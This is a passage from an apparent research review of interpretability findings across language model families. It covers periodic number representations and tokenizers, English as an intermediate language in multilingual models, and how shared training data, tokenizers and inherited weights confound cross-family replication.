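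Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found that Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 all represent numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 as further apart than a smooth logarithmic scale predicts. All of these models except Llama 3 need an extra token at each boundary. Allowing for a jump at 10 improved the fit least in Llama (by 0.023 in rank correlation, against 0.035 to 0.087 in the others), which Cacioli takes as a sign that extra tokens amplify the effect. At 100, though, the improvement in Llama was 0.319, more than in Mistral, Gemma or Qwen. The jump therefore occurs even without an extra token, but the evidence that extra tokens amplify it is weak.

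### Spikes in almost everything

*Convergent Evolution*, by Fu and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to find out where the periodic patterns come from. It starts with the Fourier transform of the number embeddings:

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\,\exp(-2\pi i \nu n)$$

Here $e(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$, $N$ is how many numbers there are, and $\nu$ is a frequency. A spike at period $T$ means that $\lVert F_{1/T}\rVert^2$ is clearly larger than the values at neighbouring frequencies.

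Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 and in recurrent models such as Mamba. They also appear in GloVe, word vectors from 2014 computed from counts of which words occur near each other, and even when Fu and colleagues replace each number's embedding with a single value, the frequency of its token in the training text. People write round numbers more often than others, so these frequencies rise and fall every ten.

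Štefánik and colleagues found that models from three families agree perfectly on the strongest frequencies in their spectra. The spikes in the raw number frequencies affect how much weight to give this result. If models inherit their spectra from how often people write each number, the spectra will agree whether or not the models have learned anything further.

Fu and colleagues therefore added a second test. They trained a linear probe to read a number's remainder after division by $T$ from its embedding, and scored it with Cohen's kappa:

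$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe, and the figures below are multiplied by 100. For $T = 10$, the remainder is the last digit, and a kappa of 85 corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

Several kinds of model were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text with Llama 3's tokenizer. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent designs, and the LSTM is a recurrent design from 1997. Muon and AdamW are optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training.

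| Last-digit kappa | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | near 0 |

The LSTM fails even though it has more power at period 10 than the transformer. The optimizer can't be the reason, since the other three do well with the same one. Word2vec, another method for making word vectors, scores 29.3, and the raw token frequencies stay at chance.

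### How a spike can hide the last digit

Fu and colleagues prove that a strong periodic signal doesn't guarantee a readable digit, using embeddings that are single numbers. Write $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is whatever comes before it, and let

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

With $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, each number's embedding is its last digit, so a probe can read that digit perfectly. With $A = B = 1$, the numbers 3, 12, 21 and 30 all have the embedding 3. The numbers from 0 to 999 have only 109 different embeddings in this case, so no probe of any kind can get more than 10.9% of their last digits right.

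The total power at period 10 and its harmonics (the shorter waves that also repeat every ten) is the same in both cases:

$$\Phi_{10} = \frac{99}{12}\,N A^2$$

$B$ is missing because the power depends only on the average embedding for each last digit. The term $Bm$ has the same average for every last digit, so it adds nothing to the differences between these average embeddings.

The published proof makes $B$ more than nine times $A$. Every number then has a different embedding, but the last digits cycle repeatedly from 0 to 9 along the line, and a linear probe can cut a line into at most ten stretches. This proves the statement about power but is less informative about visible spikes. The power at period 10 is roughly $(10A/B)^2$ times that at neighbouring frequencies. This factor is about 100 when $A = B$ and only 1 when $B = 10A$, where the embedding is a multiple of the number. The case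 $A = B = 1$ is therefore a better example of a sharp spike without a readable digit.

In a real embedding with hundreds of dimensions, what matters is the best direction $v$ for telling the digits apart:

$$\max_v \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}$$

$S_B$ measures how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are, and $S_W$ measures how much numbers with the same last digit vary among themselves. The spectrum determines the total size of $S_B$ but not whether the two kinds of variation share a direction. In the LSTM they largely do, and the ratio of $S_B$ to $S_W$ is about a hundredth of the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which give a transformer its residual stream, raised the LSTM's last-digit kappa from chance to 39.

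### What the surrounding text contributes

Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text to find out which part of the training data makes the digits readable. The spikes stayed nearly identical across all the versions.

| Training data | Last-digit kappa |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text in windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
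| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text in windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number resampled at random | chance |

Random resampling preserves only how often each number occurs. The spikes remain after resampling but the digits are no longer readable, so token frequencies alone can produce the spikes but not readable digits.

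The swapped and one-at-a-time conditions separate the information in nearby numbers from the information in the surrounding words. Swapping keeps realistic runs of numbers but puts them among the wrong words, while showing one number at a time keeps the words and hides the other numbers. The words alone give a higher score (45.0 against 28.8), but neither condition comes close to the original. Even two-token windows reach 40.6, so much of the signal must come from tokens right beside the number, such as a currency sign or the name of a month.

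*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why word statistics can produce circular representations. If how often two months occur near each other, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them, then the main components of the co-occurrence table are sines and cosines. A word-embedding method that learns those components puts the months on a circle. The predicted shapes match both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

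The circle of months also remains when every sentence that mentions two months is removed. Many other words vary with the seasons, and a month's associations with those words are enough to determine its position on the circle. Something similar may explain how Fu and colleagues' transformer learned about last digits while training on one number at a time.

This theory accounts for smooth curves better than for spikes. The association between two months or two years fades roughly exponentially with the distance between them. For a circle, that makes the strength of the $k$-th wave proportional to

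$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\pi\sigma k)^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the association fades. Each shorter wave is weaker than the one before, with no special place for a period of 10. A spike there needs something extra, such as a tendency for 20, 30 and 40 to appear in similar sentences.

### What the tokenizer contributes

Transformers can learn readable digits without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, using two random seeds for each of two optimizers. When the numbers had up to nine digits, and so took up to three tokens each, every run ended with the same spikes and near-perfect probes for periods 2, 5 and 10.

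In training on sums of up to 999, where every number is one token, the pattern differed for each seed and optimizer, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, the run with one seed learned to add pairs it hadn't seen, and the run with the other seed never did. Even in the run that learned addition, the probes couldn't reliably read digits from the embeddings.

The explanation lies in what each output token has to be. If $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ are matching three-digit chunks of the two numbers and their sum, then

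$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. For chunks 617 and 542, the total is 1,159, so the model outputs 159 and carries 1. The output wraps round at 1,000 as a clock does at 12, and periods of 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000 exactly. Sums of at most 999 never wrap, so the task puts no pressure on the model to learn any particular period.

Longer sums differ from shorter ones in more than their tokens, but Fu and colleagues controlled for this in another experiment by using six-digit addition throughout and changing only the tokenizer. The usual spikes appeared and the probes worked when the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit chunks, but not when most numbers were single tokens.

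The equation also requires the chunks of the two numbers to line up from the right. Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all cut numbers from the left, which can misalign the chunks. Singh and Strouse added commas to align them, so that 8302080 (830 · 208 · 0) became 8,302,080. Accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8% in GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% in GPT-4. Other separators in the same positions worked about as well, but separators that kept the left-to-right chunks gave no such gain. When the answer had more digits than either number, GPT-3.5 without commas got only 8.25% right, and its wrong answers nearly always had an error in the fourth digit, where the second token begins.

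Fu and colleagues also trained models on six-digit addition written in base 10, 15 or 16. Probes were perfect for periods 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for periods 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. Base 16 produced peaks at arbitrary frequencies, and probes performed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. The last digit in base 10 is equivalent to two independent remainders, after division by 2 and by 5, so a model can solve two small problems instead of one large one. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 is a power of 2 and can't be split into smaller coprime factors.

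The finding that the periods follow the numeral system is convincing. The explanation for base 16 is less secure, because parity would still be a useful clue to a sum's last digit in that base, and three bases are a small sample to generalise from. Base 9, a power of 3, and base 12, which factors into 3 and 4, would be good further tests.

### Pretrained models up to 671 billion parameters

The appendix of *Convergent Evolution* applies the probes to eight pretrained models. The figures below are kappa for single-token numbers in four of them.

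| Model | Single-token numbers | Period 10 | Period 3 | Period 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 819 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 877 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 1,000 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

All eight models score at least 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10. GPT-2 does so even though some numbers have no token of their own in its vocabulary, so a complete set of number tokens isn't necessary for these scores. Periods that share no factor with 10 are much less consistent across models. Period 3 is readable in some models and not in others, and only DeepSeek-V3 has period 7.

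Fu and colleagues also probed numbers up to 999,999 at their last token, in a middle layer, and again found near-perfect scores for period 10 in seven models. The last token always contains the last digit, which determines the remainder after division by 10. They nevertheless present this as a harder test, because the last token doesn't identify the whole number. Llama 3 splits a six-digit number such as 123456 into 123 · 456, so the last token determines even the remainder after division by 1,000. The remainder after division by 7, however, depends on every token, and all seven models score at chance on it.

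The models in these tests vary widely in architecture and size, but all of them have multi-digit number tokens. The tests leave out Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, which split numbers into single digits. Researchers could run the same probe on those families at the last digit of each number, if the target is something the last token alone doesn't determine, such as the tens digit.

### What the model has to output next

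A tokenizer also determines how much of an answer the model must produce at once. For 347 + 231, Llama 3 must produce 578 in one step, while Gemma 2 needs to produce only the 5 first and can produce the other digits in later steps. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated this effect from the way the model reads its input. They trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition and independently varied whether the input and output were split into digits or kept as whole numbers. They reversed the digits of each number, so the units came first and no digit depended on a later one.

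| Input | Output | Accuracy, five best runs | Answer digits readable at "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | first only |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | first only |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | all three |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | all three, the units less clearly |

The model's intermediate computation clearly depends on the output scheme. The paper claims that accuracy does too, and the training curves do pair up by output scheme. The best runs fit this claim less well, since among models that output whole numbers, reading the input digit by digit raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%.

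With digits in their normal order, the first digit of an answer can depend on a carry from later ones, and models that output one digit at a time then computed further ahead. The input scheme mattered here too, since a probe could read the second digit 29% of the time with digit inputs and 69% with whole-number inputs, compared with 10% by chance.

Gemma 2 9B shows a similar pattern at full scale. Baeumel and colleagues found that when the model is about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, neurons sensitive to the hundreds digit make up 70% to 90% of a typical late MLP layer. Neurons for the tens digit are numerous only in layers 28 to 31, and there are none for the units, unlike in Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

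Gemma and Qwen write numbers one digit at a time, which affects how to look for a helix in them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix for the sum at the last token before the answer, by which point their three models had to have computed the whole sum. Gemma doesn't need the whole sum there, so a poor fit wouldn't be evidence that it adds in some other way. A fair test would fit each output step separately, looking only for the digit due at that step and any carry it depends on. Of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann surveyed, 83 compared models with different number tokenization schemes without mentioning the difference.

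## English as an intermediate language in multilingual models

The mix of languages in training text varies between model families. About 90% of Llama 2's training text is English, while LLM-jp, a Japanese model, has equal amounts of English and Japanese in its training text. A mechanism that depends on the language mix should look different in these two models. Comparing families reveals less about how training text affects number representations, because numbers are in base 10 in nearly all training text.

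One candidate for cross-family replication is the finding that multilingual models appear to use English as an intermediate language. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2 on prompts that contained no English. The lens showed the English word for the answer in the middle layers, and the word in the correct language replaced it only near the final layer.

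### From "fleur" to "花"

Wendler and colleagues prompted the model to translate a word, repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. One translation prompt contains four French words with their Chinese translations and ends with `Français: "fleur" - 中文: "`, where 中文 means "Chinese". The correct next token is 花, "flower". They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could directly read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation.

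They also tested German, French and Russian, where many words take several tokens. For these they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the word:

$$P_j(\ell) = \sum_{t \in \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P(t \mid h_j)$$

Here $h_j$ is the residual stream at the last token after layer $j$, and $w_\ell$ is the answer in language $\ell$. They left out words that start with the same token as their English translation.

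When the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, translates into Chinese, the lens gives an almost uniform distribution over the vocabulary in layers 1 to 40. English is then more probable than Chinese in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese is more probable in layers 71 to 80. The 7B and 13B models, with 32 and 40 layers, show the same pattern, with the probability of English rising sharply around the middle layer.

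The exception is repeating a Chinese word, where Chinese rises alongside English or even faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect the tokenizer is the cause, because all their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones, 43% of the German and 55% of the French. Their test of Estonian in the 7B model counts against this explanation, because Estonian also overtakes English in the middle layers on the repetition task, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token.

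### Three readings

The simplest reading is that Llama 2 translates the prompt into English, works out the answer in English and translates it back. Wendler and colleagues prefer another, in which the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to others. It is also possible that the lens itself favours English, because it reads every layer through the output matrix. If $u_{\text{EN}}$ and $u_{\text{ZH}}$ are that matrix's vectors for "flower" and 花, and $h$ is the normalised residual stream, English leads Chinese by

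$$(u_{\text{EN}} - u_{\text{ZH}}) \cdot h$$

This is positive if $h$ contains the English word, but also if $h$ contains only the concept of a flower and the output matrix places "flower" closer to that concept than it places 花. The second and third readings therefore overlap, because "closer to English" partly depends on the output matrix. They differ in that, if the concepts themselves lean towards English, methods that don't use the lens should detect it too.

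Wendler and colleagues base their preference on a measure they call token energy, which compares how well the residual stream lines up with the output vectors and how well those vectors line up with each other:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t\, \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\, \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

In the 70B model, $E$ stays around 20% until layer 70 and then rises to 30%. Most of the residual stream therefore points in directions that barely affect the lens's output, so the middle layers can't contain only the word "flower". They could still contain that word along with a lot of context, which would also make $E$ low.

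### Moving a concept between languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether the concept and the language can change separately. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and another asked it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

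| Layer patched | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese (no change) |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The model determines the output language a few layers before the concept reaches the last token. The stage between these two steps is less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where the steps seem to overlap more.

These results don't rule out a separate version of each concept for each language, so Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one word across several languages. If the activation is the sum of a concept $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell}$, the average over five languages is

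$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

and the concept survives intact. If the concept and the language were inseparable, the average should be a muddle. The researchers took activations for "book" from prompts that gave the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and pasted the average over the activations for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model gave the Chinese word for "book" with a higher probability than when they used a single source prompt. Averaging over five prompts from the same pair of languages didn't help, so the improvement doesn't come merely from using more prompts.

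Averaging across languages also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. In Gemma 2 2B, Dumas and colleagues tested only whether the model could write a definition of an averaged concept, and the results were similar to those in Llama 2.

One of the five source words was already in Chinese, the target language, which may account for part of the improvement. A model that converted every word into English would also pass the test, because all five activations would contain the same English word. The test is good evidence that languages share a representation and that the model uses it, but it can't show whether that representation is English.

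*Getting More from Less* (2024), a study of multilingual training, applied the logit lens to Qwen 1.5 and Mistral 7B and found English answers in the middle layers only in Mistral. Yet Qwen 1.5 7B passes the averaging test. A model can evidently share concepts between languages without the lens showing English, although Qwen might lean towards Chinese as Llama 2 leans towards English.

### Steering in English

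Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a more English-centred account. They used steering vectors, which push a model's output towards a topic. For example, subtracting the activation for "hate" from the activation for "love" gives a vector that should make the text more about love when added while the model writes. They built vectors for 72 words from sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and counted steering as successful when the model used the target word in a coherent sentence.

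In Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B, Mixtral 8x22B and Aya 23 35B, English steering vectors generally worked best, even when both the prompt and the desired output were in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language should work about equally well if the models' concept space is language-neutral.

English could supply the cleanest examples of a language-neutral concept without being the language the model works in. Models learn mostly from English, so they may represent English sentences more precisely, and a vector built from those sentences would contain less noise. The averaging results fit this explanation, since combining languages would hardly help if each one already gave a perfect version of the concept. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) also reports that English interventions steer models on non-English text, and describes this as a shared space that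 the lens can read through the model's dominant training language.

### Replacing the plain lens

A natural check on the lens is to replace it with one that allows for differences between layers. The tuned lens first applies a trained adjustment to the residual stream, with a separate matrix $A_j$ and vector $b_j$ for each layer:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U(A_j h_j + b_j)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix. Training chooses the adjustment so that the result resembles the final layer's state. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this very reason. If the final answer is in Chinese, the adjustment can learn to turn an English intermediate state into a Chinese one and so hide the detour.

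In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared the two lenses and a third method on the same activations, in up to 12 models from eight families. The third method, which doesn't use the output matrix, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each language's activations at each layer, then checks which distribution a new activation fits best.

On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the plain lens gave the most weight to English, while the tuned lens and the distribution method gave more weight to the language of the question. The gap between the plain lens and the distribution method was especially large in Llama 3.1, between 50% and 75% of the way through the network. The two kinds of method also gave conflicting results throughout the training of OLMo 2 and of Apertus, a multilingual Swiss model, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens.

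The plain lens shows more English than the alternatives do, but neither alternative is neutral. The tuned lens has the problem that Wendler and colleagues foresaw. The distribution method learns what French text looks like inside the model, so it can detect French from the question even while the model is forming an English word. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer to check the methods against.

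Patching is a different kind of check, because the model's own later layers process the activation before anyone reads the output. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) ran patching and the plain lens on the same prompts, and the two agreed on where the languages appear. In translation into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of common English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. In translation into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic text stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and reached 0.97 at layer 33. This agreement makes it less likely that the English stage is purely an artefact of the lens. These prompts translated from English, though, so some of the English may come from the prompt. Wendler and colleagues' French-to-Chinese prompts would suit this comparison better.

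### Results by family

The amount of English detected depends so much on the method that only figures from the same method are comparable. Schut and colleagues had four models write 720 sentences each, then applied the plain lens to the layers and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared. The table gives their percentages for Mandarin.

| Family | English in the middle layers, by the plain lens | Averaging concepts across languages |
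|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | strong in all three sizes | helps in 7B and 70B |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | 55% of words in 70B | helps in 8B |
| Mistral and Mixtral | strong in 7B; 69% of words in 8x22B | helps in 7B |
| Gemma 2 | 71% of words in 27B | definition test only, in 2B |
| Qwen | none in Qwen 1.5; present in Qwen3 | helps in Qwen 1.5 7B |
| Aya 23 | 41% of words in 35B | helps in 8B |

Most of the words that appeared in English were nouns and verbs. Words such as "the" and "and" rarely appeared in English in Llama and Aya, so even when read with the plain lens, these models don't seem to compose whole English sentences and then translate them.

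The four models rely less on English the more languages their developers list: one for Gemma 2, five for Mixtral, eight for Llama 3.1 and 23 for Aya. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models rely more on English, but Aya relies on it less than Llama does, with half as many parameters. On translation prompts with known answers, Bayazit and colleagues likewise found that English was strongest in Llama 2, weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus.

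The two results for Qwen are hard to compare. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen3 shifts to English in earlier layers than two models adapted for Japanese. It counted English tokens of any kind, on tasks that included English science questions and programming, whereas the study of Qwen 1.5 looked for English versions of specific answers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that predictions inside reasoning models develop in much the same way across languages and broadly match those for English.

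None of the cross-family comparisons includes BLOOM, which the BigScience project trained on 46 natural languages. BLOOM would be a useful addition because English made up only about 30% of its training text.

The English stage exists in several model families, usually in the middle or later layers, but its strength varies and some models may lack it. The evidence for a causal role mostly concerns the representation of concepts shared across languages. Nobody has yet removed only the English part of the middle layers in each family and measured whether translation between two other languages gets worse.

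### Models trained on Japanese and other languages

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers each. One of them, Swallow, started from Llama 2's weights and was then trained on mostly Japanese text.

| | Llama 2 | Swallow | LLM-jp v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2,000 billion tokens | 100 billion more | 300 billion tokens |
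| English | 89.7% | 10% of the added text | 50% |
| Japanese | 0.1% | 90% of the added text | 50% |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 tokens | 43,176 | 96,867 |
| Middle layers on Japanese prompts | English | English and Japanese | mostly Japanese |

The intermediate language also depends on the target language. When the target was Chinese, LLM-jp's middle layers gave Japanese a higher probability than English, but when the target was French, they gave English the higher probability. The intermediate language seems to be whichever of the model's two main languages is closer to the target. However, some of the Japanese probability for Chinese targets may come from the writing system. Zhong and colleagues chose words that the two languages write differently, but pairs such as 原則 and 原则 ("principle") still share a character.

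In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, the same group (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to eight models, each specialized in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. They gave each model fill-in prompts in the language it specialized in. The four models that began as Llama 2 or Mistral showed a mixture of English and that language, usually with more English. The four trained from scratch relied mainly on the language they specialized in. In one of these, the French model Lucie, English sometimes led, perhaps because some of the English answers are also French words.

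One of these models, Jais, was trained on text that was 59% English and 29% Arabic, yet it is among those that relied mainly on the language they were specialized for, in this case Arabic. The intermediate language is therefore not necessarily the most common one in the training text. A model may only need to have seen enough text in a language to work in it when the prompt requires it.

The intermediate language can also affect the content of an answer. When Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama 2's middle layers favoured English, and the model answered "English". The Japanese models Swallow and LLM-jp answered "Japanese". This fits the idea that an English stage brings in assumptions from English-speaking countries, but the Japanese models were also trained on far more text about Japan, which could also explain their answer.

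### Is the training mix the cause?

Swallow is the most informative case because it has Llama 2's architecture and started from its weights. Across both rounds of training, about 86% of Swallow's training text was English and only about 4% was Japanese. Japanese still became visible in its middle layers, so the most recent training text may have much more influence than its share of the total suggests.

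But Swallow's developers also changed the vocabulary. Llama 2 has to spell many Japanese characters as several byte tokens, and Zhong and colleagues score a word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

If every token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token word scores 0.5 and a three-token word scores 0.125. Japanese words would therefore look less likely in Llama 2 than in Swallow even if both models gave every token the same probability. The same problem affects the comparison with LLM-jp, whose vocabulary is three times the size of Llama 2's.

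The mix of languages in the training data is easier to test as a cause than most features of that data because it varies visibly between families. Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 all have an English stage, but Qwen 1.5 and the Japanese models show that this stage isn't universal. Dumas and colleagues found the shared concepts in every family they tested. To isolate the effect of the mix, researchers could train one copy of Llama 2 further on Japanese and another on the same amount of English, both with the original tokenizer. If only the first copy developed a Japanese stage, neither the vocabulary nor the extra training could explain it.

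## Shared training data, tokenizers and ancestry as rival explanations

Developers of different model families collect text from the same websites, reuse each other's tokenizers and sometimes build on each other's weights. If the same mechanism turns up in Pythia, Llama and Mistral, any of these overlaps might explain it. One of the few clear differences between families is the proportion of English or Japanese in their training text.

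### Four explanations for a match

A mechanism can appear in several families for at least four reasons:

- Inheritance: one model started from another's weights, or learned from the other's outputs.
- Shared text: the models read many of the same documents, and the mechanism reflects something particular to them.
- Shared design: the models have the same architecture or tokenizer, which makes the mechanism easy to learn or hard to avoid.
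- Few good solutions: predicting text well more or less requires the mechanism, so models with other data and designs would learn it too.

When researchers say that models converge, they usually mean that models reach the same solution because there are few good ones. Fu and colleagues use the word more broadly, calling periodic number representations "convergent evolution" because separate models develop them under shared constraints from training data and tokenization (shared text and shared design in the list above). The difference matters for predicting which mechanisms a new model will have. A mechanism that the task requires should survive a change of tokenizer, but one that depends on the tokenizer may not.

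Shared design alone can produce a striking regularity. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the output weights of an MLP layer by its input weights, which gives a square matrix $M$, and split it into two parts:

$$M = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I + E$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. In trained models the diagonal part is unusually large. This pattern was enough to match shuffled input and output matrices with 100% accuracy in GPT-2, BERT, Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. The agreement across families seems to come from residual connections, which all these models have. When Thakur and Khoury trained two 24-layer image networks, one with residual connections and one without, the pattern appeared only in the network that had them. Matching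 accuracy in the other stayed at chance, although that network had learned its task about as well.

The effects of shared training text are harder to separate from the effects of a task with few good solutions, because the task is to predict human text. Models probably learn to bind people to countries because writers everywhere describe several people at once, rather than because of any particular website. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which compares language and vision models, acknowledges that completely independent training data is unattainable at the scale of today's models. It leaves open how to tell the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world.

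### What the families share

The EleutherAI models overlap most. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained on the Pile, a collection of English text, and lists GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Meta's OPT among the other models that used it. The Pythia models also use GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, and their parallel layers and weight initialization follow GPT-J's. Finding a mechanism in both GPT-J and Pythia is therefore close to finding it twice in one family.

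Published descriptions can understate how much training data models share. Biderman and colleagues list Jurassic-1 among the models trained on the Pile, although its own paper never explicitly says so. They found out by getting the model to reproduce training text, and its developers then confirmed it privately.

LLaMA's training text partly overlaps with the Pile, which Pythia was trained on. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) reports that 67% of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 15% from C4, a cleaned version of the same archive. GitHub, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5% each, and arXiv and Stack Exchange supplied the rest. One of the book collections, Books3, was taken from the Pile. The Pile also draws on the other sources, but with different dates and filters, so it is unclear how many documents LLaMA and Pythia have in common.

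Other developers then copied LLaMA's mixture. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an attempt to recreate it from public sources. About 70% of the training data for *TinyLlama* (2024) came from a cleaned version of that replica, and TinyLlama also uses the Llama tokenizer. Although TinyLlama has its own weights, replicating a mechanism in it is closer to replicating it in LLaMA trained with a new random seed than in a new family.

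Tokenizers are shared even more widely. Hayase, Liu and colleagues note in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) that OLMo reuses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer and that Gemma uses a subset of the one Google made for Gemini. Llama 3's tokenizer copies its first 100,000 merge rules from GPT-3.5's and adds 27,744 of its own.

Some models inherit weights from others. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) traced the layers of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B to particular layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had pruned to make them. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI, descends from Llama 2 70B, so even models from different developers can share ancestry.

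Models can also be related because one was trained on another's outputs. Google trained the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models to imitate a larger model's predictions, and Meta did something similar with the small Llama 3.2 models. These links are between models of different sizes in the same family, but Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, which links models from two developers.

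| Pair | Training text | Tokenizer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J and Pythia | the Pile | different | separate |
| GPT-NeoX and Pythia | the Pile | same | separate |
| Pythia and the first OLMo | different collections, both with much web text | same | separate |
| Pythia and LLaMA | Books3 and similar sources | different | separate |
| LLaMA and TinyLlama | mostly a replica of LLaMA's text | same | separate |
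| GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 | not published | first 100,000 merges in common | separate, as far as anyone has reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | inherited | same | inherited |
| Llama 2 70B and Miqu-70B | inherited | same | inherited |
| Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | inherited | same | inherited |

Many replications compare Llama 3 with Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2. Outsiders can't check how much training text the models in these pairs share, because none of the developers has published it.

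### What nine related models are worth

A standard formula from statistics shows how much overlap could cost. Treat each model as one noisy measurement of whether language models in general have a mechanism. If each measurement has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the average of $n$ measurements has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent measurements has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the $n$ related ones are worth:

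$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With nine models and a correlation of 0.5, $m$ is 9/5, or 1.8, so two unrelated models would be stronger evidence than these nine. Adding more related models hardly helps, because $m$ can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here. The nine models would count as about 3.5 unrelated models if the correlation were 0.2, and about 1.2 if it were 0.8.

The 0.5 is only an illustration. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation for mechanisms. Doing so would require testing many mechanisms, each in the same way across many families, and each would have to be absent from some of those families. Using one value for every pair is also a simplification, since GPT-J and Pythia are surely more alike than Pythia and Gemma.

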